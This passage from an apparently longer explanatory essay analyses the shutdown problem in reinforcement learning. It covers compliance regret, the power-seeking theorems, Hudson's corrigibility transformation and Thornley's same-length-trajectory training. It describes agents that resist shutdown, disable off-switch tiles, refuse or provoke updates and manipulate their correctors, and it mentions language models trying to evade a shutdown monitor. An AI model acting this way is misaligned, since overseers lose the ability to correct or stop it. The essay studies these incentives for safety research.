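R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Designers can use this to reward progress, for example by giving states near the goal a higher potential. A robot gains reward when it approaches the goal and loses that reward when it moves away, so it can't increase its total by walking in circles.

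Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out the effect on a run of n steps. The potential added on each step cancels the potential subtracted on the next, once we allow for discounting. Only the two ends remain:

New return = old return + γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

In a run that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the middle term disappears. Every policy then loses the same amount on average, the potential of the starting state. If the run stops at a shutdown, the middle term remains unless the potential there is zero. The 2022 paper therefore requires Φ = 0 at every terminal state. It defines a terminal state as one that the agent can't leave and that gives no reward, so a permanent shutdown qualifies.

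The third harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose the robot gets an extra 1 when it enters the tile and survives, and loses 1 when the tile shuts it down. At even odds these rewards cancel, and compliance regret is still 0.135. But the interruption loss of the direct route rises from 0.295 to 1.105, because the robot always gets the extra 1 in the environment without interruptions. The 2022 paper proves more generally that a change of this kind that makes no difference in one environment can make the average rewards almost arbitrary in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ.

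In a fixed environment, these three changes are the only ones that preserve the ranking of all policies. *STARC* takes this result from earlier work by Skalse and Abate. So if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, they also give each policy the same normalised regret, provided the range isn't zero.

### A bonus for staying on

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is optimal if shutdown stops the rewards early, because some policies then collect the constant for fewer steps than others. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that adding a constant does not change what is optimal, which is true when every policy collects it for the same number of steps.

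Suppose the robot in the tile example earns an extra 0.1 on every step it runs, and that it stays on after delivering its parcel. If shutdown were impossible, every policy would gain 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9, so their ranking would not change. With the tile active, a robot that shuts down on the second step gains only 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 0.171.

| | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
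| Detour (best policy) | 0.430 | 1.330 |
| Direct route | 0.295 | 0.831 |
| Worst policy | 0 | 0.287 |
| Compliance regret | 0.135 | 0.500 |
| Normalised compliance regret | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The worst policy with the bonus is to step on and off the tile until it shuts the robot down. Dividing by the range reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the bonus changes how much a shutdown matters relative to a delivery.

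In these figures, a policy is compliant only if it accepts the tile's normal chance of shutdown. If standing still also counts as compliant, the best compliant policy is to stay at the start and collect 0.9 without delivering anything. Compliance regret is then 0.430 and the score is 0.41.

The bonus can also create an incentive where none existed. If the tile fires 20% of the time, the robot prefers the direct route under the original reward, so compliance regret is zero. With the bonus, the direct route is worth 1.227 and the detour 1.330, so the robot gains 0.104 by disabling the tile. Even a bonus of 0.03 per step would be enough to create this incentive.

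Potential-based shaping can make the bonus harmless. Set Φ to −1 while the robot is running and to 0 in the shutdown state. An ordinary step then adds 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 to the reward, as before, but the step on which the robot shuts down adds 1. A robot that shuts down on the second step receives a total bonus of 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9, the same as if it had run forever, and compliance regret returns to 0.135. The final bonus works like Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation, except that it replaces only the lost bonus and not the lost parcel. If the designer mistakenly sets Φ to −1 in the shutdown state too, the final bonus drops to 0.1 and compliance regret goes back to 0.500.

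Episodes that end at the goal cause a similar problem, because a longer route includes the constant more times. In the warehouse, adding 1 to every step's reward cancels the robot's −1 per step. The detour is then worth 50 and the direct walk 25, so compliance regret falls from 65.5 to 25 while the normalised score rises from 0.48 to 0.50. Comparing only runs of equal length avoids the problem, since the constant then adds the same total to each run.

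### Denominators near zero

If all policies have the same value, the range is zero and so is every regret, which leaves normalised regret undefined. *STARC* avoids the division by putting the range on the other side of its inequality. Its guarantee has the form

regret ≤ U × range × distance between the reward functions

where U is a constant. With a range of zero, this correctly states that there is nothing to lose.

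A small but positive range is more awkward, because the formula still gives an answer. If the goal in the tile example were worth 0.001 instead of 1, the normalised compliance regret would still be 0.31. Invariance to scaling requires this, but it means the score can't distinguish a robot with a trivial stake in avoiding shutdown from one with a large stake. Small ranges also magnify estimation errors. An error of 0.01 in the achieved value changes the score by about 0.02 when the range is 0.430, and by 0.5 when the range is 0.02.

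Other denominators can behave worse, because the score can exceed 1. Suppose a robot guards a museum at night, where the best policy is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0.99. If the robot breaks an exhibit and achieves 0.5, dividing its regret by the gap between the best policy and inaction gives a score of 50, mostly because that gap is so small.

A fixed denominator avoids both problems. Armstrong and Mindermann limit every reward to between −1 and 1, and compare regret with the largest regret that any policy could have under any such reward function. They use this maximum to state a result by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward function. In the tile example the maximum is 18, so a compliance regret of 0.135 scores 0.75%. If the goal is worth only 0.001, the score shrinks by the same factor of 1,000, so it still reflects how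 much is at stake. But this helps only if a reward of 1 means the same thing in every task, which is no longer true if a designer multiplies one task's rewards by ten. It is safer to publish the best, worst and achieved values alongside any score, so that readers can divide by something else.

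## How can one score cover many reward functions?

Each score so far applies to a single reward function. Before deploying an agent, designers rarely know exactly which reward function it has learned or which one the principal will turn out to want. They have a set of candidates, so they need a way to combine the scores.

Suppose two warehouse robots differ in how easily they can reach their off switches. Each may have learned to deliver parcels, sort them or patrol the building. The first three rows of the table give made-up normalised compliance regrets, and the last three rows summarise them.

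| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sort | 0 | 0.2 |
| Patrol | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of goals that favour resisting | 1/3 | 3/3 |

Robot B scores better on the worst case and the average, while robot A scores better on the share. The average depends on how likely each goal is. If patrolling has a probability of 10% and the other two goals have 45% each, robot A's average falls to 0.09, which is better than robot B's. Robot A's worst case stays at 0.9 as long as patrolling has a nonzero probability.

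### The worst case without correction

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner's thesis, measures the principal's worst-case regret over a given set of reward functions. A policy's score is its highest proportional regret (the normalised score introduced earlier) under any reward function in the set. The thesis sets proportional regret to zero if every policy has the same value.

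If the set is large and the agent can't find out which reward function is true, no policy has a low score. Multiplying every reward by −1 turns the best policy into the worst one, so a policy that loses 30% of the range under R loses 70% under −R. If the set contains both functions, every policy loses at least half the range under one of them. The thesis illustrates this with two states and two reward functions, each rewarding the agent for being in a different state. The best the agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable average reward under either function.

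The set doesn't have to include negative rewards. If it contains every reward function with rewards between 0 and 1, replacing each reward r with 1 − r has the same effect.

Observing rewards along the way doesn't help if the rewards are unreliable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. They define worst-case regret as the largest cumulative loss of true reward in a class of possible environments.

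One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose the sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0 when the robot bakes cakes. The robot can't tell whether the sensor is right or the true rewards are reversed. If it spends x of its 100 steps in the shower, it loses 100 − x in the first case and x in the second. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 50, and no robot could lose more than 100.

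Everitt and colleagues prove the same factor of two for any agent, provided that every true reward function and every pattern of corruption is possible. They don't find this surprising, because without restrictions the reward signal has no connection to the true reward. They then assume that some states are safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even with these restrictions, agents that reason statistically about the corruption can have nearly the maximum regret in environments with no traps and plenty of reward. They could have assumed instead that the signal is always close to the true reward, but the shower would violate that assumption.

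A designer can learn little about a particular agent from its worst-case score over a very large set of reward functions, because even the best possible agent scores badly. The designer has to rule out some reward functions first, or give the agent a reliable way to learn about the reward functions later.

### What later correction can guarantee

A supervisor can supply the missing information by correcting the agent. The thesis assumes perfect corrigibility, so the supervisor can switch the agent to the best policy for the true reward function. It acknowledges that this assumption is optimistic, and sets aside the possibility that the agent avoids correction or moves out of the supervisor's range.

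As explained earlier, correction after t steps limits proportional regret to 1 − γ^(t+k) if the agent can always return to its starting state within k more steps. This holds however bad the agent's mistakes are, because the worst policy could repeat the same mistakes forever. Write m = t + k, and let D be the discounted true reward that the agent collects while it goes wrong and comes back. If it behaves optimally from then on, its total value is D + γᵐV(best), so its loss is

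(1 − γᵐ) V(best) − D

An agent that repeated those m steps forever would get D/(1 − γᵐ), and the worst policy gets no more than that. D is therefore at least (1 − γᵐ) V(worst), which means the loss is at most

(1 − γᵐ) [V(best) − V(worst)]

Dividing by the gap between best and worst gives the limit. The limit is below one half only if m is at most 6 when γ = 0.9, or at most 68 when γ = 0.99. For larger m, the guarantee is no better than the score of one half that an uncorrected agent can sometimes achieve.

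The thesis proves that the regret is zero if only the long-run average reward matters and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then do anything before the correction without incurring regret, as long as the correction eventually comes.

Neither guarantee applies if the agent does something irreversible first. The thesis gives an example in which the agent's first move commits it to one of two branches, and the supervisor can correct it only afterwards. If some of the possible reward functions favour each branch, every policy has the maximum worst-case regret. (The thesis considers only policies that don't randomise. Tossing a fair coin would reduce the worst case to one half.)

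Two moves can have the same worst-case score even when one is much more sensible than the other. Suppose a robot must go through one of two one-way doors before anyone can correct it. The left door leads to a single room and the right door leads to a hall with nine rooms. Only the room where the robot ends up matters. Going right keeps more options open, but both moves have a worst-case score of 1, because the principal might value only a room behind the other door.

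Worst-case regret stays the same if the designers put probabilities on the reward functions and then prepare for the worst distribution, because that distribution puts all its weight on the worst reward function. The thesis then abandons worst-case regret as too restrictive.

### Shuffling the rewards

Counting reward functions does distinguish the two doors. If we shuffle ten different rewards among the ten rooms, the best room is behind the right door in nine out of ten arrangements. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used this kind of argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They call this seeking power, where power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

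Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with Pac-Man. The character can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them, and death is the best outcome in two. In each of those two, swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple gives an arrangement that favours survival. No two swaps produce the same arrangement, so at least twice as many arrangements favour survival as favour death.

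With n suitable swaps, survival wins in at least n times as many arrangements as death. A set of swaps is suitable if it meets three conditions:

- Each swap changes the agent's choice from death to survival.
- The new reward function belongs to the set under consideration.
- Different swaps never produce the same reward function.

The second condition can fail if the designers have influenced the rewards. For example, if they always give shutdown the highest reward, swapping that reward with another produces a function they would never write, so the theorem doesn't apply.

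The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli require only that its decision procedure be "retargetable", meaning that changing its inputs in the right way changes its choice. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its inputs, isn't retargetable. They also consider the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where "down" is one of five possible first actions. If the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many arrangements favour one of the other actions as favour "down".

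The results for shutdown depend on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to value later options. An agent that maximises average reward over the long run tends to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, such as permanent shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical discussion of these arguments, points out that avoiding shutdown does not amount to disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't argue for this at length. Even if they are right, an agent might prevent a shutdown without taking control away from humanity as a whole.

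### Which goals favour accepting an update?

We can count goals the same way for goal updates. Suppose a robot has ten steps to reach dock A, B or C, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. At the start, it can disable its update mechanism and then go to any dock. If it leaves the mechanism enabled, its programmers update its goal and it goes to dock A.

If the reward depends only on the final dock, accepting the update is never better than disabling the mechanism, because the robot can go to dock A in either case. The two options tie if dock A has the highest reward, which happens in a third of the ways to assign three different rewards to the docks. With k docks, the share is 1/k.

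Now suppose the reward can also depend on whether the programmers updated the robot. There are four possible outcomes: the robot ends up at dock A after an update, or at A, B or C without one. Accepting is strictly optimal only if the first outcome has the highest reward, which is true in a quarter of the arrangements. With k docks, the share is 1/(k + 1).

The programmers want the robot to accept an update to any dock, because a robot that accepts only updates to the dock it already prefers isn't very useful. If the reward depends only on the final dock, then for the robot to accept every update, all three docks must have the same reward, which leaves it no reason to prefer one delivery to another.

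If the reward can depend on the update, the programmers can make every outcome after an update better than every outcome without one. The robot then accepts all three updates. But in a warehouse where the programmers would normally leave the robot alone, it has an incentive to provoke an update. This violates the 2015 paper's third condition, that the agent should have no incentive to press its own button.

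The programmers could instead try to make the robot exactly indifferent to updates. Suppose docks A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2 without an update, and any dock is worth 1 after an update. The robot is then indifferent between accepting an update and going to dock A without one. But if dock A closes, the best it can get without an update is 0.5, so it would rather provoke an update. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation avoids this problem because it depends on the robot's expected reward at the moment of the change rather than on a fixed reward for each outcome.

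All of this assumes that the programmers' choice of update doesn't depend on what the robot does. If it does, the robot may be able to bring about an update that suits its original goal. It then has less reason to avoid correction, but more reason to manipulate the people who correct it.

### How much do the weights matter?

A count of reward functions treats a gain of 0.001 from avoiding shutdown the same as a gain of 1. An average accounts for the size of the gain, but it requires a probability distribution over reward functions.

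Suppose a robot can either shut down or stay forever in one of n rooms, and we measure its long-run reward per step. In the first version, the rewards for the rooms and for being shut down are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the second version, the designers fix the reward for being shut down at 0.9. The average gain in the table is the average compliance regret, where compliance means shutting down.

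| Rooms | Share that favour resisting, random shutdown reward | Average gain | Share that favour resisting, shutdown reward 0.9 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.25 | 19% | 0.01 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.41 | 61% | 0.03 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.49 | over 99.9% | 0.09 |

With 99 rooms, nearly every reward function favours resisting in both versions, but the average gain from resisting is more than five times as large in the first. With two rooms, the higher shutdown reward in the second version reduces the share of reward functions that favour resisting from 67% to 19%. The worst-case gain is 1 in the first version and 0.1 in the second, regardless of the number of rooms.

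Turner and colleagues measure power with an average of this kind. For a state s, they calculate

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward in its starting state. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If all rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever, the state it chooses from has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards.

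The difference of 1/6 is smaller than the average gain of 0.25 in the table for two rooms because POWER compares being shut down with being forced to stay on. It therefore subtracts the losses in cases where shutdown would have been better, while compliance regret counts those cases as zero.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewards the agent for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The shuffling argument doesn't require a particular distribution, because it applies to the arrangements of any one reward function. But to turn a count into a probability, we still have to decide how likely each arrangement is.

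The thesis shows how much the probability that an action is optimal can change when the distribution over reward functions changes. If two distributions never differ by more than 0.1 in the probability they give to any set of reward functions, the probability that a given action is optimal also differs by at most 0.1. For example, if resisting is optimal for 90% of the first distribution, it is optimal for at least 80% of the second.

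Small changes to the rewards themselves can change the share a lot. Suppose one distribution always gives a tiny reward for staying in the first of two states, and another always gives the same tiny reward for staying in the second. The rewards hardly differ, but the probability that staying in the first state is optimal falls from 1 to 0. POWER is more stable here, because it can't change by more than the total amount the rewards must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. But multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies POWER by ten and leaves the share unchanged.

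### Goals that fit the training data

In practice, training makes some goals more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the shuffling argument to goals an agent might have learned. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal, which they call the training-compatible goal set.

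For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the data fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters move the coin, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, but can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards in these new states don't affect its behaviour in training, so swapping them produces another training-compatible goal. They swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent gets the shutdown reward only once, unlike in the table above.

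Suppose the agent can reach a charging station on its third step and return every four steps after that. With γ = 0.9, counting from the first step, these visits are worth the station's reward multiplied by 0.9² + 0.9⁶ + 0.9¹⁰ + …, or about 2.36. If a goal gives 10 for shutdown, 4 for each visit to the station and nothing elsewhere, shutdown is worth 10 and the station about 9.4. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 4 and the station about 23.6, so the agent avoids shutdown. The argument requires an agent that looks far enough ahead. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.27, and shutdown remains the better choice after the swap.

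If there are n suitable states to swap with, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. With nine such states, that is at least 90%. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set. Their other simplifying assumptions include that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative.

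In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who finds another person's albino snake unattended could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Most people would walk away, even if they had never seen an albino snake, because they have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in training may therefore honour them in new situations.

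This is a strong objection to the 90% figure because it removes the reason to give the swapped goals equal weight, although it doesn't affect the swaps themselves. CoinRun supports Thorstad here, because an agent that reliably runs to the end of new levels has clearly generalised from its training, though to the wrong goal. An agent trained mostly to finish tasks might likewise learn to keep working when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad accepts that a lack of training on shutdown requests could be a problem, but points out that the theorem isn't evidence for it.

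Clark makes a related point about the theorem, which assumes that the agent's goal fits the training data instead of assuming that the agent is optimal. Whether current frontier systems represent shutdown as a loss is a separate, empirical question. Turner has also warned against reading the theorems as predictions about trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward changes the network during training but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise reward.

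### Comparing goals one at a time

Turner's non-obstruction criterion avoids the choice of weights. It asks whether people could achieve each of their possible goals at least as well with the AI switched on as with it switched off. For a set S of goals, an AI is non-obstructive if

V(P; on) ≥ V(P; off) for every goal P in S

Both values measure how well people achieve goal P when they try to. If people can correct the AI, the first value includes the benefit of correcting it.

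Suppose a warehouse team might want its parcels at dock A, B or C. One robot heads for dock A by default but accepts correction, with some delay. Another guesses which dock the team wants and can't be corrected.

| What the team wants | Robot off | Correctable robot | Uncorrectable robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Dock B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Dock C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

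The two robots have the same average, but only the correctable one is non-obstructive, because the other leaves a team that wants dock C worse off than it would be with no robot running. Each comparison involves a single goal, so multiplying that goal's rewards by ten changes nothing, and nobody has to weigh a success at dock A against one at dock C.

The result still depends on which goals are in S. Every goal in S counts equally, even one the team would almost never have. If S includes the goal that no robot should ever run, every robot is obstructive.

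Whether an AI is non-obstructive also depends on how well people would do with it off. If the team stops training its staff to move parcels by hand, the value with the robot off might fall to 0.2 for every dock. The uncorrectable robot would then be non-obstructive, although it is no better at its job. Carey and Everitt's test of the same name has a similar weakness, which is why they separately require that a shutdown leave people with an acceptable outcome.

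## Can an agent accept correction without losing value?

The correctable robot in the last example accepted correction because the example was set up that way. Designers of a real robot would have to find a reward function that produces this behaviour, preferably without making the robot worse at its job. Hudson's corrigibility transformation rewrites the agent's reward function so that accepting an update never reduces the agent's reward. Elliott Thornley and colleagues instead train agents to be indifferent to how long they run. Both Hudson and Thornley's group report little or no loss of performance, but neither performance measure includes the value lost when an agent is shut down.

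### The transformation, step by step

In this version of the tile example, the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time, and the robot can refuse the request without penalty. As before, the direct route takes five steps and the detour, which disables the tile, takes eight. The transformation has four steps.

1. **Make the agent myopic.** Set its discount factor to 0, so that it considers only the immediate reward for its next action. Then make that reward equal to the action's value Q under the original goal, which is the total discounted reward that the agent predicts will follow. The agent now has no later reward to protect, but the prediction still falls when a shutdown is likely. Without the option to refuse, the robot would still take the detour, for 0.430 instead of 0.295.
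2. **Let the agent refuse updates for free.** Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update and one that accepts it. Refusing on the direct route is worth 0.590, so the detour is pointless. The robot has one remaining reason to resist, and it acts on that reason through a single yes-or-no choice.
3. **Pay for acceptance as if it were refusal.** Both versions of an action earn the predicted value of the refusing version. The robot is now indifferent between accepting and refusing.
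4. **Break the tie.** Add a small bonus δ to every action that accepts updates.

The new reward for an action a is therefore

R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

The table treats each route as a single action and sets δ to 0.1.

| Route and choice | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Detour, refuse | 0.430 | 0.430 |
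| Detour, accept | 0.430 | 0.530 |
| Direct, accept | 0.295 | 0.690 |

The option that was worst under the original goal is now the best. Any positive δ gives this result, because it raises both accepting options equally and leaves the gap between the routes at 0.160. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation, by contrast, must match the value the agent expects to lose.

The robot receives δ for being willing to accept an update, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. A reward for shutting down would give it a reason to keep stepping back onto the tile until it triggered a request. The robot also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that tampers with the reward calculation comes too late to change that reward.

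Letting an agent refuse updates without penalty removes its incentive to evade them only if it would lose some value by evading them in any other way. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage an action that prevents updates with no loss of value, and recommends ensuring that the agent loses at least a little value by disrupting the update channel. An agent can also disable the channel as a side effect. If the button lay on a four-step shortcut to the goal, that route would be worth 0.656 and the robot would press the button on its way.

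An extension covers the agents that an agent builds, as the 2015 desiderata also do. It lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its successors too, and subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that would not itself be corrigible. The penalty is larger than the difference between any two action values, so no gain can outweigh it. But someone has to list the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests approximating the list, for now, with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

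### What "no loss" means

Hudson's main result, Theorem 3.1, applies to every "basic" goal G, meaning one whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. It states that the transformed goal G_C is corrigible. It also states that, under a condition explained below, one optimal policy for G_C takes the same underlying actions as an optimal policy for G, with the same probabilities, while always accepting updates. For this policy,

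V_T(agent with goal G_C) = V_T(agent with goal G)

Here V_T is the expected discounted reward under the original goal up to the time T when someone first sends an update signal through a designated channel.

Condition 1 requires that goals affect the world only through actions. If two agents differ only in their goals and take the same action in the same circumstances, each possible next state of the environment must be as likely for one as for the other. Their chances of having a particular goal next can differ, but only because each agent may have some extra chance of keeping its current goal. A manager who gives the best equipment to robots known to accept correction would violate the condition. Hudson expects violations to favour the transformed goal for reasons like this.

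In the tile example, both sides of the equation are 0.295. Half the time no request comes, and either robot reaches the goal and earns 0.590. In the other half, the count stops at the tile, before either robot has earned anything. But the robot with the original goal then refuses the request and delivers its parcel, so its full value is 0.590. The transformed robot shuts down, so its full value remains 0.295. The entire interruption loss comes after T, so the equation excludes it.

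The theorem also leaves out what the principal gains from the shutdown. Suppose again that the tile fires when a colleague is in the corridor, and that a collision would lower the principal's return by 1. A robot that refuses the shutdown is worth 0.590 − 0.5 = 0.090 under R*, while the transformed robot, which accepts it, is worth 0.295. The principal is 0.205 better off with the transformed robot, although the two robots are equal under the theorem.

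Compliance regret under the original reward R rises from 0.135, when the robot could resist only by taking the detour, to 0.590 − 0.295 = 0.295, when it can refuse without losing reward. Under R_C it is zero, because the best policy overall is compliant. The transformation therefore gives the agent a different goal without making the original one any more compatible with shutdown. If training failed and the robot kept pursuing R, it would have a stronger reason to resist than before and could do so without taking the detour.

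Hudson also proves that, under Condition 1, no other corrigible goal leads to a higher value under G. This comparison assumes that the agent's goal persists through any update sent over a designated channel. Both the comparison and Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility use the best policy for a world without interruptions as their standard, so an agent that meets either one has equally little reason to prepare for a shutdown.

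### Tiles and fruit

The transformed reward depends on a prediction of what would happen if the agent refused updates, and in most environments nobody can calculate this exactly. Hudson uses an actor-critic network, in which one part (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts their value. The critic has to learn from examples of refusal, but the actor is learning to accept. When no request arrives, the "accept" and "refuse" versions of an action have the same consequences, so either can train both predictions. When a request does arrive, Hudson suggests letting actions labelled "accept" sometimes refuse during training.

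The first experiment extends Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid. The route to the goal crosses two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. Only one is a designated channel for corrections, and each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable only the undesignated tile. It can refuse a shutdown only at the designated tile. The goal is worth 32, with γ = 0.95.

Hudson compared the transformation, with δ = 8, to four alternatives: ordinary actor-critic training, the same training with a reward of 2 or 128 for accepting a shutdown, and a version that could not refuse shutdowns. Each method had 64 training runs, and every run began with 512 demonstration episodes in which the agent refused shutdowns, followed by 1,024 of the agent's own episodes. The table gives the percentage of trained agents that showed each behavior in a test with both tiles active, except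 for the last column, which comes from a separate test with both tiles switched off.

| Method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled designated tile | Reached goal | Reached goal, tiles off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 100 |
| Reward of 128 | 9 | 75 | 11 | 86 | 98 |
| Reward of 2 | 6 | 78 | 11 | 86 | 98 |
| Ordinary training | 6 | 78 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
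| No refusal | 0 | 0 | 63 | 48 | 100 |

Since the tile fires only 90% of the time, an acceptance rate of 89% is close to the maximum. The agents that could not refuse mostly learned to disable the tile instead, which free refusal is meant to prevent.

The last two columns show the limits of the theorem. With the tiles off, the transformed agent does as well as any other. With both tiles active, it reaches the goal in 11% of runs, compared with 88% for ordinary training. Ignoring discounting, its average goal reward is 3.5 instead of 28. This is a large loss, though a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdowns will consider it acceptable.

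The comparison with the reward of 128 may show that the transformed reward is easier to learn, rather than that a large reward for shutting down gives the wrong incentive. A reward of 128 is four times the value of the goal, so an optimal agent would accept a shutdown, and would even return to the tile to get one. The trained agents did neither, which suggests that they hadn't finished learning the optimal behaviour. All the agents started out trained to refuse, but the transformed agent receives its bonus for every accepting action, while the others receive theirs only when a request arrives and they accept it.

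The second experiment tests goal updates. An agent earns 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it has a 90% chance of sending an update signal. An agent that accepts the update switches to a policy that picks ripe fruit and avoids unripe. Hudson trained each method 32 times and tested every trained agent in 1,024 random environments, at three densities of fruit. The rewards for accepting an update were 1 and 64, and the transformation used δ = 2. The table shows how often the agents accepted an update.

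| Method | Fruit on 60% of tiles | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Reward of 64 | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| No refusal | 30% | 48% | 65% |
| Reward of 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ordinary training | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The agents that could not refuse avoided supervised fruit. At the highest density, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of it, while agents with ordinary training picked 7.8. Avoiding it also reduced the ripe fruit they picked from 8.1 pieces to 5.4. Part of that drop is a loss from evasion, since they passed up fruit they valued to avoid an update.

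Hudson's main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each agent's choices and those of an agent trained with no update signals. The divergence is zero if the two agents choose every action with the same probability, and it grows as their choices differ more. Hudson doesn't score these agents by regret. The transformation had the lowest divergence, though the reward of 64 came close. The two differed mainly when the only fruit next to the agent was ripe, because agents trained with the large reward often ignored it and went looking for supervised fruit.

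Two policies can diverge without any loss of value. If one agent reaches a fruit by going left and then up, and another by going up and then left, their choices differ at the first step but neither loses anything relative to the other. Two agents that disagree only at one crucial junction can have a low average divergence and very different returns. Low divergence is good evidence that updates didn't distort the agent's behaviour, but it can't be converted into any of the losses defined earlier.

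Hudson also described the transformed goal to several language models in a prompt, and they then tried much less often to evade a monitor that could shut them down.

### Not caring how long the agent runs

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) want an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition they abbreviate to POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is the time this takes. Such an agent would choose three coins over two if shutdown came after eight steps either way, but it would have no preference between two coins with shutdown after four steps and three coins with shutdown after eight.

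They define an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference. An agent indifferent between a short run and each of two long runs would also have to be indifferent between the two long runs, but their agent prefers the long run with more coins. No single utility function can represent such preferences. Compliance regret across runs of different lengths is therefore undefined in terms of the agent's own preferences, although an observer can still calculate it in coins.

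To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same short task many times in a series, and it earns less for a trajectory length that it has already chosen often. On the i-th repetition, the reward for a coin worth c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the main experiment.
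- N is how many times the agent has already chosen the present length in this series.
- k is the number of possible lengths, so (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up under an equal split.
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of this length.

Suppose an agent can choose between two run lengths and chose the long one on all of its first ten runs. On the eleventh run, it earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 times the usual reward if it chooses long again, or 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 times the usual reward if it chooses short. If it had instead chosen each length five times, both multipliers would be 1.

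DReST agents can't tell one run from the next, so the best they can do is choose a length at random each time. An agent that could count its runs would alternate between the lengths instead. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises this reward splits its runs equally between the lengths on average and collects as much as possible within each.

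### Scoring within each length

They use two measures. **Usefulness** is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" depends on the length of the run:

Usefulness = Σ Pr(length l) × [average collected in runs of length l] / [highest possible average in runs of length l]

**Neutrality** is the entropy of the lengths, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread:

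Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length l) × log₂ Pr(length l)

With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

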